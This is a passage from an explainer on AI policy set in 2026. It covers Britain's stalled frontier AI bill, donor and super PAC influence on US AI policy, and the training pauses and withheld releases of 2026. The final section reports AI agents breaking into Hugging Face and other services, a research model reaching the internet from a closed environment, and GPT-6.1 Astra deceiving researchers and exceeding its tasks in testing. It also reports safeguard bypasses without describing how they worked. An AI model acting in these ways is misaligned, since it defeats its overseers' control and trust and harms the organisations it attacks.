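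In June 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the bill would be delayed by at least another year because Kyle now wanted a broader one that also dealt with copyright. Even the consultation on the bill was running late by the time a witness, in published evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, described the government's public position as "uncritical and deregulatory".

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet. But the government's September 7 written update on AI listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government had made no commitments by the deadline for its reply, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

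Ministers then acted on cybersecurity. On October 12, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary", and on October 19 the government proposed an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help officials find out how AI security incidents happen, and detailed regulations would follow after consultation.

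Commentators disagreed sharply about how much the bill would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that ministers would gain broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. The bill could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thought the bill addressed only a small part of the problem. He described a power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, while companies would report near misses voluntarily. When asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to provide one in writing. The actual scope will depend on the regulations. MPs were still debating the bill in late November, and even on Smith's reading it would apply to developers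 mainly through their part in the security of essential services.

### The critics' case

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said that Narayan's October plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". According to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she also complained that incident reporting was still under consideration and might apply only to the victims of incidents, such as operators of essential services.

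Unions have objected since the Bletchley summit. On its eve, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and more than 100 other organisations and campaigners called it a missed opportunity that had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most. Mary Towers, the TUC's specialist on technology at work, told peers and campaigners that AI was already intensifying work and reducing people's control over it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords Holmes warns of increasingly urgent need to regulate AI*.

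MPs made the most detailed case in November 2026, when the Commons business committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers had assured the committee they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models meet it. The committee listed ten weaknesses, including the lack of any power to demand access to models or halt unsafe development. It wanted a regulator, separate from the institute, with the power to pause risky training and suspend services, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

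Ministers' answers support part of the argument. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, and Lloyd (2025), replying for the government in *AI Security Institute*, described the institute's research. In January 2026 a minister told Parliament that working closely with the companies had let the institute test more than 30 models, and said "we think this is the best way to proceed" (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). Narayan named the institute first when asked in May 2026 how the government would ensure responsible development.

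But these critics do not want less testing, and the people most afraid of extinction also want binding law. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, wants Britain to license frontier developers, and reminded ministers that they promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. Fear of catastrophe therefore led to both the institute and some of the strongest demands for a law.

### What the institute could do without legal powers

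The institute has about 100 technical staff and a budget of roughly $80 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it an extra £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and have got models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. Ministers say developers have used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Companies have a commercial reason to cooperate because they get skilled testing at public expense.

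The institute can't make a company act on what it finds. In June 2026 a peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, including some that might give users instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The peer did not say whether Anthropic had fixed those flaws first.

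Access is also voluntary. On September 1, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. *Politico* reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let American officials test new models before Britain did, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, answered MPs' concerns by pointing to its "trusted relationships" with developers and its test of GPT-6 Astra before release. By mid-October the institute was testing new American models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

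A British law would not necessarily have given Britain access to Mythos 5.1 for testing. Parliament could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The law would be more effective for models on general sale, because a developer would have to submit the model for testing or lose its British customers.

Without a statute, the institute also depends on ministers, who could rename it and define its remit in a speech. MPs have limited power over it. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

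Still, the institute's advice seems to have influenced Burnham. It wrote to him on November 29, and the next day he told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, he has committed to pushing for major safeguards before Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. His office acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient. If a frontier bill follows, the institute will have helped bring about binding law, which critics say it replaced.

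### Growth, Washington and copyright

Economic growth is the longest-documented motive for avoiding binding AI law. The 2023 white paper promised a "pro-innovation approach" in its title, and Labour's January 2025 plan opened with the same economic hopes. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, cited that plan and replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems where people use them. In June 2026 a minister's foreword to the *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) stated the aim of making Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. Growth policy explains why governments of both parties avoided a broad AI law, but it explains less well why Labour shelved a narrow bill that would have applied to a handful of developers and left nearly every British business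 unaffected.

Relations with Washington fill that gap. Most of those developers are American, and Trump's administration opposes foreign regulation of American technology companies. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and the *Guardian*'s report on the bill appeared within two weeks. The report relied on unnamed Labour sources, and no minister has publicly said that the bill was delayed to please Trump. But the timing is consistent with that explanation, and Britain has much to lose from a quarrel. Smith points out that it has no general-purpose model developer of its own. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States, even though Britain had no frontier law.

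A dispute over copyright took up much of 2025. The government had proposed letting developers train on published work unless its owners opted out, and the House of Lords repeatedly tried to add protections for artists and writers to a data bill. In The Entrepreneurs Network's *Open letter on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), AI founders and investors asked ministers to resist. Kyle responded with a cross-party working group and a report due within nine months, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). The dispute gave ministers a reason to put off an AI bill that the same peers could have amended. But the government published its copyright report on March 18, 2026 (UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026)) and still had no frontier bill nearly six months later, so copyright explains only part of the delay.

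The evidence suggests that ministers delayed binding AI law because of concerns about economic growth and relations with Washington, and that the institute made the delay easier to defend in Parliament. Without the institute, they would have had the same reasons to wait.

### What British law covers

British law already reaches many present harms, mostly through statutes that Parliament wrote without AI in mind.

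| Harm | What the law covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The Equality Act 2010 applies to decisions by software as well as by people | No specific duty on private employers to test hiring software for bias |
| Misuse of personal data | Data protection law, including a right to contest significant automated decisions | Parliament loosened the limits on fully automated decisions in 2025 |
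| Sexual deepfakes | It is a crime to create or share intimate images of adults without their consent | Many of the tools and sites are abroad |
| Harm at work | Employment, equality and health and safety law | No general right to be consulted about AI management tools |
| Unsafe general-purpose models | Fragments of data, consumer and online safety law | No duty on developers to test models or report incidents |

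Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, lost access to the Uber Eats app after its facial checks failed to recognise him. He brought a discrimination claim and received a settlement in 2024. The Equality Act covered his complaint, but he had to bring the case himself, with help from the equality regulator, after the harm had happened.

At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, and they told the human rights committee in February 2026 that lack of resources was a serious obstacle (Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). This is the best evidence that frontier safety took money from work on present harms, since the taskforce had received ten times as much as the regulators' fund. But nobody has shown that the regulators would otherwise have got the money, and the sums are small for a government budget.

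Regulators are still adapting old law to new products. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) explained for the data protection regulator in November that developers of consumer AI agents must already be able to show how they comply, but detailed guidance will not arrive until spring 2027. Workers have waited longer for new protections. In April 2024 the TUC published a draft bill that would have made employers consult unions about high-risk AI and given workers a right to human review of decisions. Neither Conservative nor Labour ministers adopted it.

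Labour's manifesto promised both frontier rules and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The government has enacted the ban and backed a new offence covering AI models built to produce images of child abuse (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025)). Two and a half years after the election campaign, it had not introduced the frontier bill.

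## Has philanthropic money bought undemocratic influence over AI policy?

Donors who fear an AI catastrophe have paid for congressional staff, think-tank research and campaign groups, and some ideas their grantees promoted appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Trump revoked that order, Congress has passed nothing like it, and nobody has shown that a donor dictated a provision. Critics have a stronger case when they complain that voters could not easily see who was paying, though the same complaint applies to the companies and investors on the other side.

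The main donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Many of its staff belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists rank human extinction among the most important problems.

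### The fellows in Congress

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, described more than a dozen AI fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created the year before. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments, on two congressional committees and at think tanks.

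Horizon selects, trains and pays the fellows, and the host office supervises their work. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in Congress or federal agencies. Fellows may do much of what ordinary staff do, and an Open Philanthropy web page listed drafting legislation and educating members among their tasks.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told Politico that the programme did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. But in an August 2022 document, it said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Selecting people who already care about a subject is normal for a fellowship, but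 it can tilt the advice a senator gets even if nobody gives the fellows instructions.

Disclosure was partial. Fortune (2023) wrote that the group was "covertly" wielding influence. That overstates the secrecy, because Horizon's website named the fellows and their hosts. But Open Philanthropy would not say how much it had spent on the fellows beyond its initial grant of nearly $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have a policy interest.

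### Where the grants went

Politico and the funders' own records give these amounts.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | 2019 | $55 million | Launch of the centre |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Further support |
| Horizon's first fellows | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | Salaries and programme |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million | Grant to the group behind the 2023 extinction statement |
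| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Several initiatives |

These grants total about $131 million, and nearly three-quarters of the money went to CSET, which also works on subjects such as chips and defence. The list is incomplete. It omits, for example, several grants to the Center for a New American Security, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI.

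RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the October 2023 gift at his discretion, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, a record kept by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. He divided it among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a fund for research aimed at policymakers.

The link to California's SB 1047 is weaker. The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is the lobbying arm of the charity in the table, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, which is better known for campaigning for guaranteed income. Open Philanthropy's $5.2 million went to the charity more than a year before Senator Wiener introduced the bill. The grant helped build an organisation that later backed the bill, but that is not evidence that the donor had any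 part in writing it.

### From RAND to the executive order

RAND, a think tank, has advised the American government since the 1940s. Three ideas its staff promoted in 2023 can be traced part of the way towards official text.

Licensing is the best-documented case. On April 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by eBay's Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and that it was "not a RAND report", and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND later explained that the document was not final. Matheny recommended licensing to the House science committee, and in September Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework that included it. Nobody has shown that they used Alstott's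 text, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly proposed licensing in May. Congress never enacted licensing.

RAND also wanted cloud companies to identify customers who rented a lot of computing power. In September 2023, *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that the White House was considering such a rule, and that it would be a win for both RAND and OpenAI. Microsoft had proposed the idea too. A version appeared in Biden's order five weeks later and led to the unfinished cloud rule. The provision might well have appeared without RAND, because companies had asked for the same thing and Trump's 2021 order had already moved toward such a requirement.

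RAND's role seems to have been largest in the requirement that developers report large training runs. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order. Best of AI's *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role* lists the evidence as an AI researcher's account and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. In October 2023 Matheny told colleagues that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action expected the following week, according to Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. "Informed" could mean that officials had read a paper or that they had copied a paragraph. No RAND draft is public, so outsiders cannot compare one with the final wording.

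RAND's spokesman defended its advice, saying the organisation exists to do research and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). The unnamed researcher thought RAND had crossed a line by recommending key provisions instead of helping officials carry out their own priorities. Outside experts suggest provisions to governments all the time, though, and by that standard most of them would have crossed the line too. Staff at RAND were also uneasy, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter.

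The order also covered much more than RAND is reported to have worked on. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) lists sections protecting patients, workers, consumers and students. AGORA's database entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), includes directions to reduce algorithmic discrimination.

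### The critics' case

Critics worry that one donor can pay for advice that seems to come from several independent sources, even if every grant is legal and every fellow honest. In September 2023, Alstott and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, testified to the same Senate subcommittee about long-term risks from AI. A senator who heard both and then read a briefing by a Horizon fellow might have counted three independent experts, although Open Philanthropy had funded all three employers. Donors who pick people with similar beliefs can produce this agreement without corrupting anybody, and it is hard to detect because each expert is sincere.

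The donor also had ties to companies that new rules would affect. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance and recommended the October gift to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the group's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In September 2023, the month before RAND received its largest gift of the year, Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

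Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought licensing would entrench the leading companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress gives technology only brief attention, so whoever reaches lawmakers first may use up the one chance to legislate.

The financial version of this charge is weaker. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and Anthropic, the company closest to him, publicly rejected the licensing policy that his grantees were promoting. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Some effective altruists had nearly the opposite worry. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, a commenter on the movement's forum relayed the activist Holly Elmore's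 complaint that the movement's institutions avoided funding public campaigns for a pause in order to keep their influence with AI companies. If she is right, the ties made the funded advice milder.

### What the defenders say

Privately funded fellowships are older than the AI debate. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and TechCongress places technologists there. Zwetsloot defends such fellowships, arguing that Congress employs too few people who understand technology and is therefore vulnerable to corporate lobbyists. He hoped that the programmes would one day be unnecessary.

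Defenders also point out that legislators make the decisions. Heinrich's office said that his fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's fellow worked mostly on a biotechnology commission. Legislators still control their votes, but fellows may influence drafts, since a busy senator often sees only the options that staff have prepared. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic profile by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Supporters consider this a success, though a critic would see it as a pipeline for philanthropic influence.

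Defenders say the work is public, which is true of testimony and published reports. But dozens of congressional staff had seen Alstott's licensing proposal, which was not public.

Critics of Open Philanthropy soon had wealthy backers too. Raji said in 2023 that civil rights groups were badly outmatched, but a few weeks after the Politico story the ten foundations made their joint pledge, much of it for the causes she had in mind.

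### Industry money and the 2026 midterms

Companies have lobbied Washington on a far larger scale than safety donors have. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta reported about $24 million in 2024, although that total covers every subject it lobbies on. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 3,400 lobbyists working on AI in 2023 and found that corporations and their trade groups had hired 85% of them. According to Legis1, Open Philanthropy's lobbying arm filed two reports for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 paid to the same firm. Neither report listed a lobbying issue.

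Groups on both sides of AI policy have organized to spend on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 to promote light national rules that override state laws. Public First, a rival network, formed months later to support stricter rules.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
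|---|---|---|
| Largest known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million | Anthropic, millions to an affiliated nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Total midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
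| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The donor figures for Leading the Future and the sums for the Bores race come from Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the figures for gifts to Public First come from Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Sataua also cites a tracker with a lower total, $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. That total would leave out state contests such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million.

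On either measure, safety money kept pace with the industry network. CNBC's count, relayed in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, puts groups favouring safeguards at $39 million by October 20, against about $34 million for Leading the Future. The usual defence that safety donors are small beside the industry they want to regulate therefore does not hold for this contest, though it holds better for technology money in general. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mostly to Republicans. Those donors had many aims besides AI.

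Neither network got much for its money. Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost his Democratic primary in June by 39% to 35%, although his side outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. The industry defeated a candidate it disliked, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and held a similar position. In the general election, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, which explains much of its high success rate. Its largest bet was the South Carolina Senate race, where a sister committee helped it spend $4.8 million on Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI committees had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races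 called.

Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, one of its winning candidates. It also backed Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Its support for Rutinel is a small counterexample to the fear that money aimed at preventing AI catastrophe always competes with work on present harms.

The spending can do harm even when the candidates it supports lose. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told *WIRED* that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of regulating at all, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If a legislator stays silent to avoid an $8 million campaign, there is no record of it. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate,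 so the group's backers need only enough allies to block a bill. Those allies may not be reliable. Byron Donalds, the Florida governor-elect whom the network supported, later came out for state AI rules that its donors oppose.

Super PACs must name their donors, but both networks have parts whose funding is harder to trace. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes Build American AI, a nonprofit arm of Leading the Future that can run issue advertisements without saying who paid. According to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says broke federal disclosure rules. Anthropic said that its gift to Public First's affiliated nonprofit could not pay for elections. That restricts the gift itself, but a nonprofit that no longer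 has to raise money for its policy work can raise more for something else.

### Who has investigated

Congress's first formal complaint came in December 2023, when leaders of both parties on the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the new AI Safety Institute. They worried that NIST was choosing outside research partners without enough openness or competition. Politico reported that the agency had planned to fund RAND. The following April, the institute appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher with ties to effective altruism, as its head of AI safety. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), a conservative opinion piece, called the appointment part of an "infiltration" and claimed that Christiano put the chance of extinction at 50%. Christiano had in fact written that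 he saw a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of very powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would by then have irreversibly damaged its future in some way.

In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy served his subpoena during dinner and that OpenAI demanded his private messages with legislators about the bill. Encode denied taking Musk's money. OpenAI had a legitimate question about funding, but a demand for correspondence with legislators went well beyond that question, and a small group has to pay lawyers to resist it.

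Most inquiries in 2026 have come from Republicans, who mainly suspect foreign money. In July Rep. Gooden's office (2026) asked the Justice Department to examine whether groups campaigning on AI had disclosed funding linked to hostile governments. Republican chairmen of the House energy committee asked the FBI about foreign campaigns against data centres, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts*. The chairmen relied on reports from two advocacy groups, the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power the Future. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that November, a result too lopsided for a foreign campaign to explain plausibly, and local opposition has more to do with concerns such as electricity bills than with extinction. Neither request seems to have led to a public finding.

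In September the Trump administration accused effective altruism of promoting AI doom. Critics called this a distraction from public concern about AI, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The same month, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that Anthropic's allies were funding organisations that warn about AI. Companies have also faced questions. In May the House Oversight Committee asked Sam Altman about possible conflicts between his job and his personal investments, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists dozens of promises by lawmakers to investigate technology companies once Democrats take over in January, with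 a focus on Nvidia, Google and federal surveillance contractors.

### A test for both sides

Private influence over a public decision is undemocratic when voters cannot see, answer or undo it. Each of these problems is worse if the funder has a financial stake in the decision. Spending money on politics cannot be undemocratic in itself, or all political spending by unions, churches and environmental groups would be undemocratic too.

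| Case | Could the public see who paid? | Did the payer have a financial stake? | Could opponents answer? | Could elected officials undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellows | Partly; names public, later funding withheld | Indirectly, through Anthropic | Yes, but with fewer staff in Congress | Yes |
| RAND and the 2023 order | Grants public, drafting advice private | Indirectly, through Anthropic | Not while the advice was private | Yes, and Trump did |
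| Leading the Future | Partly; a nonprofit arm hides donors | Yes | Yes, and Public First did | Yes |
| Public First | Partly; an affiliated nonprofit need not name its donors | Yes, through Anthropic | Yes, and Leading the Future did | Yes |

Private drafting advice is the worst of the safety-side cases, because nobody can rebut a proposal they have not seen. Industry also gives advice privately, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did on the unpublished White House testing framework. Disclosure was inadequate in all four cases, but elected officials kept control in each, so "bought" is too strong for what the money did.

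Disclosure would be easy to improve. Offices could publish who pays each fellow, and Stretton's rule would keep fellows from working on bills in which their funders have an interest. Officials who take outside advice on drafting a regulation could publish that advice with the regulation, whoever sent it.

A conflict-of-interest rule would have to cover legislators too, since no law stops members of Congress from owning shares in the companies they oversee. The Nation's *How Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* found that at least 106 members, or their spouses or dependent children, held AI investments worth between $82.8 million and $325 million, and that 44 of those members sat on committees that deal with issues such as AI safety and chips. Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government review of new models, reported household holdings of $8.5 million to $38 million in companies including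 Nvidia and Microsoft.

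## What have AI pauses and withheld releases cost?

The AI pauses of 2026 delayed training and releases for weeks at a time, and no company has published their financial cost. In all but one of the main cases, the trigger was a breach, a bypassed safeguard or misbehaviour that had already been observed. The six-month pause that an open letter requested in March 2023 never happened, so the gravest predictions about a long pause remain untested.

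### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and a government moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published days later, explained that the signatories did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market.

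No company paused its AI work in response to the letter. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) covered it. In May, less than two months into the proposed pause, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The letter therefore did the companies almost no harm, and the objections to it were predictions about what a pause would do.

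Andrew Ng argued that better models would help people in education and health care, and that a government moratorium on a technology officials did not understand would set a terrible precedent. Marc Andreessen made a moral argument that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He expected AI to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so he thought any slowdown would cause deaths, and he called the preventable ones "a form of murder". Like the argument he was attacking, his relies on predicted deaths. Its strength depends on what a pause delays. Delaying every future medicine by six months would be a terrible loss, but delaying a better chatbot by six months would cause few deaths unless doctors and researchers were about to use it.

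Nora Belrose, who led research on the inner workings of models at the nonprofit EleutherAI, gave three arguments in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would make catastrophe more likely.

1. Safety researchers learn by experimenting on the best available models. During a pause they would have only models like GPT-4 to work with.
2. Chips and algorithms would keep improving. When the pause ended, developers could use all the accumulated gains at once, and AI might advance in a sudden jump that society could not absorb.
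3. Research would move underground or to countries with looser rules.

Other critics thought the letter asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought six months was nowhere near enough.

### What stopped in 2026

| What stopped | When | Trigger | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| All access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12 to July 1 | Government order after researchers got round a safeguard | Ended |
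| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; largest run held until August 28 | Hugging Face break-in; signs that Astra was a dangerous hacker | Ended |
| Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments at Anthropic | Several weeks; disclosed August 31 | Breaches during tests | No end date announced, as far as is known |
| OpenAI's frontier training and internal use | September 20 to October 1 | A research model reached the internet | Ended |
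| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Model exceeded its instructions in testing | Abandoned; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17 |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November to January at the earliest | No incident | Continuing |

The government caused the first interruption. Three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5, it received an export-control order that forced it to switch the model off for everyone. *Claude Fable 5 is currently unavailable, here's what actually happened* (Moeed, 2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department and that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed it.

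Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic considered the lapse minor but trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

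OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July and hacked four other services, according to Fortune (2026). The company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. The pause on its largest planned run lasted longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on August 28, while the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

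That month Anthropic argued that it had no need to slow down, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On August 31 it disclosed in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during such tests.

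In September an OpenAI research model got limited internet access from an environment that should have been closed. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, then resumed both on October 1. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of "11 days", which puts the start at September 20. The public learned of the pause on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

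OpenAI also canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026).

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. He will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

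### Breaches or fear of extinction?

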